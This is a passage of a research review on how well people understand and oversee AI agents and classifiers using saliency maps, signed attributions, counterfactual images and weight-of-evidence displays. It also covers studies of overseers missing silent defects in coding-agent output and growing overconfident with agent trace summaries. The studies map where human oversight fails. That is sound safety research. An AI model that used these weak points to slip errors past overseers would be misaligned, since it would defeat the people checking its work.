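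The bars significantly improved accuracy among the 127 people who judged the driving agents and the 159 who judged the Pac-Man agents. Showing important moments instead of random ones helped only in Pac-Man. The bars also helped people identify some small preferences. For the driving agent's preference for speed over changing lanes (8 points against 5), accuracy was 55 per cent with bars and important moments, 44 per cent with bars and random moments, and 26 per cent or less without bars. For a Pac-Man agent with a similarly small preference, even the best groups were right only about 30 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among three answers.

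The Pac-Man result is weaker than it looks because the researchers decided which answers were correct by watching the agents play and checking their value estimates, which are the numbers the bars display. This is less of a problem for the highway result, because the reward settings define the agents' priorities. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. The preferences also concerned only positive rewards, so people had to compare the bars' heights but could ignore their signs.

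### Images of what would change the agent's move

A counterfactual image shows a slightly altered frame in which the agent would act differently. If Pac-Man takes a detour but would go straight in an image without the ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such images help people understand three Pac-Man agents. People saw five important moments for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to that agent's strategy. They earned one point per agent for choosing the right object and no wrong ones. The average score out of 3 was 0.80 for people who saw no counterfactual images, 1.18 with images from an older method and 1.65 with images from the new one. The difference between 0.80 and 1.65 was statistically significant (p = 0.001), although the group with the new images had only 23 people.

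The images may not have worked in the intended way. When the researchers fed the new method's images back to the three agents, the agents changed to the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time. With the older method's images, they did so 20 to 28 per cent of the time, yet people still seemed to learn something. They may have learned just from seeing which objects changed in the images.

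Knowing an agent's goal did not help people decide when to use it. Participants also chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer, and the images made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but the agent that survived about nine times as long as the others had the lowest score, because hunting blue ghosts earns so many points.

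### Where the studies agree

All three studies suggest that people learn more about an agent's goals from its behaviour, expected rewards or altered scenes than from a map of what influenced one move. So does the earlier experiment with green saliency maps on Pac-Man. In a 2022 summary of that experiment, Huber and colleagues explain that people reading a map of an agent must work out how the highlighted objects affect its long-term plans, as well as recognise them, which is all that a map of an image classifier requires. Comparing scores across the studies would be unwise because the questions, scoring and number of possible answers differed.

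Ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy in these studies, but people were not always overconfident. Towers and colleagues write that participants in all three studies performed poorly despite high confidence, which describes their own results better than the others. In the study by Septon and colleagues, the bars made people more accurate without a matching increase in confidence. With the counterfactual images, the group that understood the agents best was probably less satisfied than the group with no images. A one-sided test for greater satisfaction gave p = 0.996, which implies about 0.004 for a test in the opposite direction.

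## Experiments with classifiers: highlighted regions and evidence for and against

Only a handful of experiments have had people use saliency maps to judge agents, but dozens have had people use them to judge classifiers. A classifier only assigns each input to a class, such as "cat" or "fracture", so it has no next move or goal for people to judge. The classifier results therefore bear mainly on an overseer's judgments of what the system reacts to and whether its output is correct.

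### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classification and similar tasks. Of these, 47 compared performance with and without a map: 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. These numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find, say, a benefit for one kind of image and no effect for another. Tiny and large effects are counted equally, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance.

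The task made a bigger difference than the saliency method.

| What people had to do | Usual effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Find a bug or bias in the classifier | Helpful |
| Learn how the classifier tells two similar classes apart | Helpful |
| Learn when the classifier will confuse two similar classes | No help |
| Classify images themselves | Little or no help |
| Learn a new category, with maps as feedback | Helpful |

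Small differences in what people had to understand could change whether maps helped. In one set of experiments, people always had to predict the classifier's answer. Maps helped when the classifier was good at telling two similar kinds of leaf apart, but not when it often confused two species of fox. Müller suggests that the fox maps failed because they looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions. An auditor would have the same difficulty telling an agent that seeks the coin from one that heads for the end of the level.

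The task in the Breakout experiment with hint pixels was to find a bias, which is the task where maps have the best record. But even in this kind of task, people who saw maps did not fully reject biased classifiers. The maps exposed classifiers that relied on a misleading feature, but not those trained on wrong labels or given randomised weights. Some AI experts also stopped looking for more bugs once a few examples seemed to show one.

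Maps tended to be more helpful for judging the classifier when its prediction was wrong, but they helped people judge the image only when the prediction was right. In one medical study, maps made physicians more accurate when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose disease in normal images. An overseer deciding whether an agent's action is correct is in much the same position as these physicians.

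How useful maps looked also depended on what they were compared with. People with maps usually did better than random guessing, but they were rarely more accurate than the classifier alone. In 19 of the 25 studies that compared plain maps with extended maps or other explanations, the plain maps did worse. In every study that tested them, maps that also showed what the network had recognised in the highlighted area did better than plain maps. This favours displays like the CoinRun interface, which used colour to show the kind of object, although none of these studies tested that interface.

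Müller excluded studies that used videos, and among the 68 studies included, the closest thing to an agent was a set of chess puzzles. At least 62 per cent of the studies recruited laypeople, so they are also limited evidence of what trained auditors could do.

### Agreeing more, whether or not the AI is right

Müller cites five studies in which maps made people agree more often with the AI without making them more accurate. In one, maps increased agreement with the AI's low-confidence predictions and reduced agreement with its high-confidence ones. In another, clear maps that highlighted sensible regions led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. The 455-person study of colour maps, in which people accepted two thirds of the wrong predictions, fits this pattern but had no comparison group without maps.

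People may judge an AI's answers less accurately when they like its explanations. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people an AI's answers to questions about a text. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw words highlighted by other people, some saw highlights from integrated gradients or LRP, and others saw written explanations or none. Participants who saw the integrated gradients highlights gave the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but had the highest scores. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but across all participants, those who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations scored significantly higher.

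Pafla and colleagues point out that distrust helps when half of the answers are wrong. With an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same distrust would mostly produce false alarms. The safer conclusion is that an explanation should not be adopted just because people like it.

### More accurate maps and better understanding

Researchers who develop saliency methods usually try to make them more faithful, assuming that people will then understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 people. The researchers drew jagged curves, each with either an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B) hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A simulated AI classified the curves by this feature alone, and a heatmap highlighted the feature's location. The researchers controlled how correct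 the heatmap was by sliding it sideways. At 70 per cent correctness, for example, it missed 9 of the feature's 30 time points and covered 9 irrelevant ones instead.

Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's classification of another 20 without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who named the right feature |
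|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants were clearly less accurate when the heatmaps were 70 per cent correct than when they were 85 or 100 per cent correct, and reducing correctness to 55 per cent made no meaningful further difference. The effect of reducing correctness from 100 to 85 per cent was inconclusive, plausibly anywhere from a loss of 15 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of 2. These averages combine people who had worked out how to use the heatmap with people who had not. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others were near chance. At 70 and 55 per cent correctness, nobody got more than 15 right.

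People's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were only 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent still agreed, although the group as a whole was barely more accurate than chance. Such ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so an overseer can't rely on a feeling of understanding to detect a bad heatmap.

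The experiment is good evidence that an incorrect map can make an explanation nearly useless and that a correct map may still not be enough. It is less informative about signed displays because its heatmaps were unsigned, so people had to decide for themselves whether the highlighted stretch was a peak or a valley. A signed map of the score for class A would have revealed the answer by showing peaks and valleys in different colours. The incorrect heatmaps also highlighted the wrong places, whereas attribution methods can highlight the right object with the wrong sign. Nobody in the experiment saw curves without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the worst heatmaps were harmful or just uninformative.

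A map that scores better on the usual mathematical tests does not necessarily help people understand the model better either. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, randomly assigned 166 people to maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backprop. Participants used the maps to judge how accurate an image classifier was and which images it would get right. The researchers also measured trust and satisfaction, and scored the maps on faithfulness, stability, conciseness and how well they matched the object's position.

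The three kinds of evaluation disagreed. Grad-CAM helped people most with the tasks, Guided Backprop had the best mathematical scores, and trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Before the experiment, Kares and colleagues predicted that Guided Backprop would do best with people. Some mathematical scores were related to people's performance, but often in the opposite direction to the one expected. In the earlier sanity checks, Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. A method can therefore do well on several standard metrics while depending little on what the network has learned.

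### Two colours for and against a label

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested a signed display for images, which used LRP to colour regions red if they supported a label such as "train" and blue if they counted against it. The amount of blue depends partly on an LRP setting that controls the weight of negative contributions, and no blue would appear if that weight were zero.

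Sixty-four people predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new images, based on 12 similar examples that included both its successes and its failures. The half who saw signed maps of the examples were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for the rest (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. The maps also led people to mention more of the image features that such maps can show. No group saw the same maps without signs, so the experiment can't show whether the blue regions had any effect.

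One result in Müller's review counts against using two colours. Radiologists looking for bone fractures were more accurate with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present or absent. The difference appeared only among the less experienced radiologists. This result may not apply to signed attributions, because a colour for "fracture absent" describes the diagnosis and not necessarily how a region affected the network's output.

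For text, *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2024) used integrated gradients to highlight words that supported the label "misogyny" or "racism" in green and words that counted against it in red, so the most offensive words would usually be green. The 114 participants rated how far they agreed with the label for each of 20 sentences, before and after seeing information about the model. One group saw the highlights, one saw a list of the words most relevant to the label across the training data, and one saw both.

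None of the three displays significantly changed people's ratings. A moderate effect is still possible, because the researchers chose group sizes to detect a large effect, and the standard error for the highlights was almost three times the estimate. The experiment also measured persuasion rather than accuracy, since participants gave their own opinions and there were no correct answers. Most people probably already had a firm view of the sentences, many of which contained obvious slurs. The highlights did help one participant notice that the model had not highlighted a racist phrase at all, which would be useful to someone auditing the model even if it didn't change their view of the sentence.

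*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied a task closer to oversight, in which a person decides whether a classifier's alert is a true or a false alarm. In the first experiment, 102 students judged ten cases in which a classifier had predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged each case first from the person's details and the classifier's confidence score, then again with signed SHAP values for each detail.

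Accuracy was 59 per cent without the SHAP values and 61 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference. A further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than 5 percentage points. A second experiment, with 57 people and a classifier that predicted whether pupils would pass mathematics, also found no significant effect on accuracy.

The SHAP values did affect how people reasoned. In one case in the second experiment, 11 of the 29 people who saw a large SHAP value for the pupil's absences mentioned the absences, compared with only 2 of the 20 who saw no SHAP values. People also used the signs to check the classifier against common sense. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered the predicted chance of a high income, which seemed backwards, so they gave less weight to the classifier's low confidence. This check is sensible in principle, but a surprising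 sign is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, because it can also come from the baseline or from correlated inputs.

These effects were small or null, whereas the gain in the hotel-review experiment was about 10 percentage points, probably because the green and red words there revealed the classifier's answer. The colours could not do this in the alert experiments and the hate-speech experiment, where people already knew the answer, or in the signed image maps, which covered only the examples. An overseer can usually see what an agent has done or is about to do, so the smaller effects are probably the better guide to how much signed displays would help.

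Lai and colleagues also ran an experiment with BERT, a more complex language model. Signed highlights from LIME helped people more than unsigned highlights based on the model's attention weights. The two displays differed in method as well as sign, so this is weaker evidence that signs help than their main result. Explanations from the simple classifier helped people more than those from BERT, even though BERT was more accurate (90.9 against 86.3 per cent). In a small preliminary study, all 12 people who had learned from highlighted examples were confused about why particular words counted as genuine or deceptive, and they made up their own reasons. The word "Chicago", for instance, is a sign of a fake review because people who have never stayed at a hotel tend to name the city instead of specific places nearby, but a red highlight shows only that the word counts against the review.

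### Weight of evidence

The closest test of organising evidence into "for" and "against" comes from research on decision support. In most AI advice, the software gives an answer and then explains why it is right. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this pattern "recommend and defend". In 2023, Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the software presents evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one, and the person decides.

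Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a display using weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature x of the case, the weight of evidence is

$$\mathrm{woe}(h \mid x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar h)}$$

where $\bar h$ means that one of the other hypotheses is true. The value is positive if the feature is more likely under h than under the alternatives, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

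Suppose a house may have a low, medium or high price, each equally likely at first. An old building is typical of 60 per cent of low-priced houses, 30 per cent of medium-priced ones and 10 per cent of high-priced ones. For "low", the alternatives average 20 per cent, so the weight is log(0.6 / 0.2), or about +1.1 with natural logarithms. If good construction is found in 10, 40 and 70 per cent of the three groups, an old and well-built house has these weights:

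| Feature | Low price | Medium price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Well built | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Although neither feature supports "medium", it has the highest total because each of the other prices has one feature strongly in favour and another even more strongly against. A signed explanation of the winning answer alone would contain only the middle column of the table, so it would not show how the other prices compared.

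Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge the prices of 12 houses by dividing 100 points among three possible prices according to how likely they thought each one was. The model got six of the houses wrong. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction.

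The table shows how often people chose the same price as the model. The Brier score measures the gap between people's confidence and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with its evidence | 82.19% | 73.86% | 8.33 points | 0.290 |
| Evidence without its label | 58.75% | 54.21% | 4.54 points | 0.295 |
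| Evidence for all three prices | 75.58% | 53.30% | 22.28 points | 0.267 |

People who saw evidence for all three prices were much better at agreeing with the model only when it was right. Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with the model's mistakes in both groups that did not see it. But the group with labelled evidence for every price still agreed with about 76 per cent of the model's correct answers, compared with about 59 per cent for the group with unlabelled evidence. All three groups took about 18 minutes. The improvement in the Brier score was statistically significant but small, and even the best group was poorly calibrated. Someone who put 50 per cent on every answer would score 0.25 whatever the outcome, which is better than any group's score.

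The poor result for unlabelled evidence is relevant to signed saliency displays because a map with positive and negative panels is equally hard to use if the overseer doesn't know whether it explains the value estimate, the chosen move or some other output.

The experiment does not show that signs help, because every group saw both positive and negative evidence. No group saw the prediction together with the evidence for all three prices, so it is unclear how much of the benefit over the first display came from hiding the prediction and how much from showing the alternatives. The model was also unusually easy to explain, because it was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent, and had only six features.

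The display could also mislead people. In a follow-up with 95 new participants who explained their choices, all the evidence about one house favoured "medium", with strong evidence against "high". Everyone who used the full display chose "medium", but the true price was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. The display correctly described a model that was wrong about the house.

### Newer tests of pros and cons

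A newer experiment, Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), did not find the same improvement in decisions. Benk and Miller showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme, such as a category linking some of the words, was present. The help came from GPT-4 outputs, which were right 70 per cent of the time. One group had no help, three groups had a recommendation (alone, with an explanation, or with tools to explore alternatives), and one group could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

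Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. The groups did differ in how much evidence people needed before they said yes. To measure this, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two cases apart from their readiness to give one of the answers.

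Suppose one person says yes to 50 per cent of real themes and 16 per cent of false ones, while another says yes to 84 and 50 per cent. If half of the themes are real, both are right 67 per cent of the time, and under the theory they are equally able to tell real themes from false ones. But the second person says yes to about three times as many false themes. All three kinds of recommendation made people readier to say yes, and the recommendation with an explanation had the largest effect. People who had help but no recommendation had about the same threshold for saying yes as people who had no help. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones but did not prevent this shift.

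For an overseer, saying yes might correspond to approving an action, and an overseer with a lower threshold would approve harmful actions more often. The size of this risk is uncertain because the participants were solving word puzzles and their answers had no consequences.

Splitting advice into parts may have a similar limitation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received overall advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time, and some also saw separate advice based on each type of input, an explanation, or both. The share of trials in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8 per cent with overall advice alone to 66.9 per cent with both the separate advice and the explanation, which was still below the 75 per cent they would have reached by accepting all of the advice. People became more willing to follow the AI, but no better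 at telling its correct advice from its mistakes.

Access to the underlying facts may be more useful than any of these displays. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could open two source documents for each claim. They used the AI's prediction in about 73 per cent of cases when it was correct and 36 per cent when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made little difference to how often they did so. Participants reported that the documents were more useful than anything else on the screen. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and some used them to find errors in the AI's explanations. Unlike a saliency map, which is evidence about how the model reached its answer, the documents are evidence about whether the claim is true. For an agent, the nearest equivalents are the game frame, the file it has edited or the record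 of what a tool returned.

Evaluative AI is still at an early stage. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using formal models of argument, in which evidence can support or attack a hypothesis and several AI systems can debate it. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea with users.

### From coloured pixels to rival hypotheses

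A split saliency display and a weight-of-evidence display can both have "positive" and "negative" columns, but the signs mean different things. An attribution compares a model's output with its output at a baseline, which requires no alternative hypotheses. Weight of evidence compares how well two or more hypotheses predict something that a person has observed.

The units also differ. A person can check the statement "The house is old" and weigh it against other knowledge. A cluster of red pixels becomes a statement of this kind only after someone decides that it shows a coin, that the network treats it as a coin, and that the coin matters for the question. Experts disagreed about such decisions even in CoinRun, where the objects are simple drawings.

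The difference is greatest for an agent's goal. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a CoinRun agent seeks the coin or heads for the end of the level. A coin in the positive panel is weak evidence, because both kinds of agent could produce the same map of an ordinary level. The table uses invented probabilities to compare this evidence with the result of moving the coin.

| Observation | Probability if the agent seeks the coin | Probability if it heads for the end | Weight of evidence for "seeks the coin" |
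|---|---|---|---|
| The coin has a positive attribution in an ordinary level | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| The agent runs past a coin that researchers have moved | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.89 |

The attribution could be large and correct and still provide almost no evidence about the goal. Adding up the weights of many similar maps would not help, because the maps would come from the same agent in the same kind of level and so would not be independent evidence.

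This approach would be harder to apply to real agents than to house prices. Le and colleagues could estimate their probabilities from 1,920 houses of known price, but there is no comparable collection of agents with known goals. An auditor would have to guess the probabilities or train many agents to measure them. The method also compares only the hypotheses the auditor lists. If the agent heads for the end of the level but the auditor lists only "seeks the coin" and "avoids enemies", the method cannot identify the right goal, however much evidence there is.

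## Studies of people overseeing working agents, and their overconfidence

People who supervise language-model agents mostly do so without saliency maps. They read the agent's messages, look through its code or screenshots, run tests and decide whether to accept the result. Experiments on this work provide almost no direct evidence about signed displays, but they do measure how often overseers notice that something is wrong and how sure they feel when they have missed it, which are the things a signed display would have to improve.

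### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people six short Python tasks and an agent to write the code. The researchers controlled the agent's code, which was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two and had a visible defect in two. The silent defects passed the automatic checks, while the visible ones made the checks fail and brought up a comment about the problem. Participants could edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

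In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
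|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without targeted checks of this kind. Most failures happened because people did not know what to check. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. People who produced evidence that revealed the defect usually fixed it (26 of 35), but in five cases they had the evidence on the screen and did not understand it.

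After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. For the 43 silent defects they failed to fix, 34 ratings (79 per cent) were 4 or 5. The design made high ratings likely because participants could keep working until they were satisfied with their code. For the same reason, an overseer's confidence is a poor warning of missed defects. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for the silent defects participants fixed and 4.12 for those they missed.

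Participants saw their results before starting the second round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their confidence on these tasks hardly changed (from 4.17 to 4.09). So their overconfidence shrank because they got better at finding defects, but they remained poor at telling which of their own solutions were wrong.

The time people spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone to repairs. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also informative, at least when each person's ratings were compared with each other. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher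 for the one they caught. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate success.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure. If the alertness had simply worn off, people should have gone back to fixing about 39 per cent of silent defects, the rate among those who had not yet met a visible failure, but they fixed only 9 per cent. Perhaps seeing a correct result makes people less careful than they were before any visible failure, but chance may well have exaggerated the drop.

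The defects differed greatly in difficulty, and people fixed between 8 and 75 per cent of them depending on the task, so the overall figure of 39 per cent cannot be applied to other code. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they did not seem worth much effort.

### Reviewing a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent operates a web browser and other software for its user. It leaves a trace, a long record of its plan, actions, reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review traces from Magentic-UI, one such agent. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

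In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary interface to run three errands at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and used an estimate, and only three people noticed.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the supporting screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. One such assumption was that the family did not want guest passes.

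| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so differences in task difficulty could explain part of the ranking. The reasons people gave for their judgments are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or that the agent had shown its evidence. A saliency map that highlights sensible objects could reassure an overseer in the same way.

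For the last study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it uncertain, and a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking an item showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

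| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole difference arose because they rejected two fewer right answers with the new one.

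The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, so their confidence gave some indication of whether the answer was right. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. Confidence after a missed error rose by 0.85 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88), but this estimate is imprecise because it compares 11 missed errors with 11 others. The gain in speed was 0.65 standard deviations, and its confidence interval includes zero.

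Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to participants' overconfidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar than they would be in everyday use.

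A better interface can improve accuracy on questions about what an agent did. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people to find facts, such as how an agent had spent its time, in the records of two long research tasks. With a new visual interface, they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93 per cent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with the older one. One exceptionally low score of 50 per cent with the older interface accounts for some of the gain in accuracy. The records contained the answers to these questions, whereas in the aquarium example overseers had to notice that the price was missing.

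### Automation bias

Psychologists call part of what happened in these studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and too little on other evidence. It produces omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the system despite contrary evidence. Missing a silent defect because the automatic checks passed is an omission error.

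In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested both with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button at certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

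| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid did better overall because it was right so often, but they missed far more of the events it did not announce. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but students with the aid put the figure at about 81 per cent on average. An exaggerated belief in the aid therefore cannot explain why they failed to check it. Telling overseers how often an agent makes mistakes may do little to make them look for the mistakes.

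The effect can be large among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

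Other evidence suggests a smaller problem. In a study of pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases, while AI advice improved performance overall. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an effect of effort in an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when this took extra work.

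Explanations have not reliably solved the problem. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's wrong advice 60.6 per cent of the time when the aid was transparent about its reasoning and 51.3 per cent when it was not. That difference could easily be chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. This fits the experiments in which saliency maps made people agree with a classifier whether or not it was right.

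### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil discovered this. People rated their understanding of everyday devices, wrote step-by-step explanations of a few, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capital cities.

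Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using a signed display. The display was a table of loan applications with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Cells were red if they raised the estimate and blue if they lowered it, with stronger colour for larger SHAP values. In the main experiment, 107 online workers rated their understanding of the model five times on a scale from 1 to 7.

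| When people rated their understanding | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without colours | 4.33 |
| After exploring the signed display | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.64 |

They got an average of 2.66 of eight predictions right, when guessing would have given about 1.86. So after seeing the signed display, people thought they understood the model fairly well but had very little ability to predict it. Their confidence fell only when they saw their results, not when they took the prediction test, and it ended lower than before they had seen any colours.

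A second group of 40 people worked with a moderator present, spent longer on every stage and made slightly more correct predictions, 2.85 on average. Their ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to write an explanation. Asking people to explain a model in writing may therefore expose the illusion, but perhaps only if they take it seriously.

The experiment shows that people overrated their understanding while using signed attributions, but it is weaker evidence that the attributions caused them to do so. Participants already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before they saw any explanation. No group continued without the colours, so the later increase of 0.42 points could come partly from spending more time with the data.

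*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested how people judged systems that answer questions about images. In one condition, the researchers impaired the systems' ability to recognise colours and showed participants wrong answers, either alone or with the systems' explanations. The explanations raised the median rating of overall competence from 1.0 to 2.0. They also raised ratings of colour recognition, although the researchers had expected the explanations to reveal the impairment.

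Explanations do not always raise people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Better Together?* (2024), most of the novices who studied explanations of an AI system rated their understanding the same afterwards, but said in interviews that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a higher standard. People can therefore learn something and still rate their understanding the same or lower.

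### Showing people where an update changed the agent

One method that has made people's trust follow an agent's quality more closely is to show them two versions of the agent in a scene where the versions perform very differently. *Assessing Policy Updates* tested this with 280 people and an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, people corrected the agent's moves, and the software then offered a new version that agreed better with their corrections. The new version was not always an improvement, as the researchers had warned participants.

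One group got only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new versions side by side in the scene they had just corrected, in a random scene, or in the scene where the versions' scores differed most. The scenes with the largest score difference helped most when an update had made the agent worse.

In the group that saw no demonstrations, about 65 per cent of updates improved the agent's average score, so someone who accepted every update would be right about two thirds of the time but would never catch a harmful one. The contrasting scenes corrected this habit of accepting every update.

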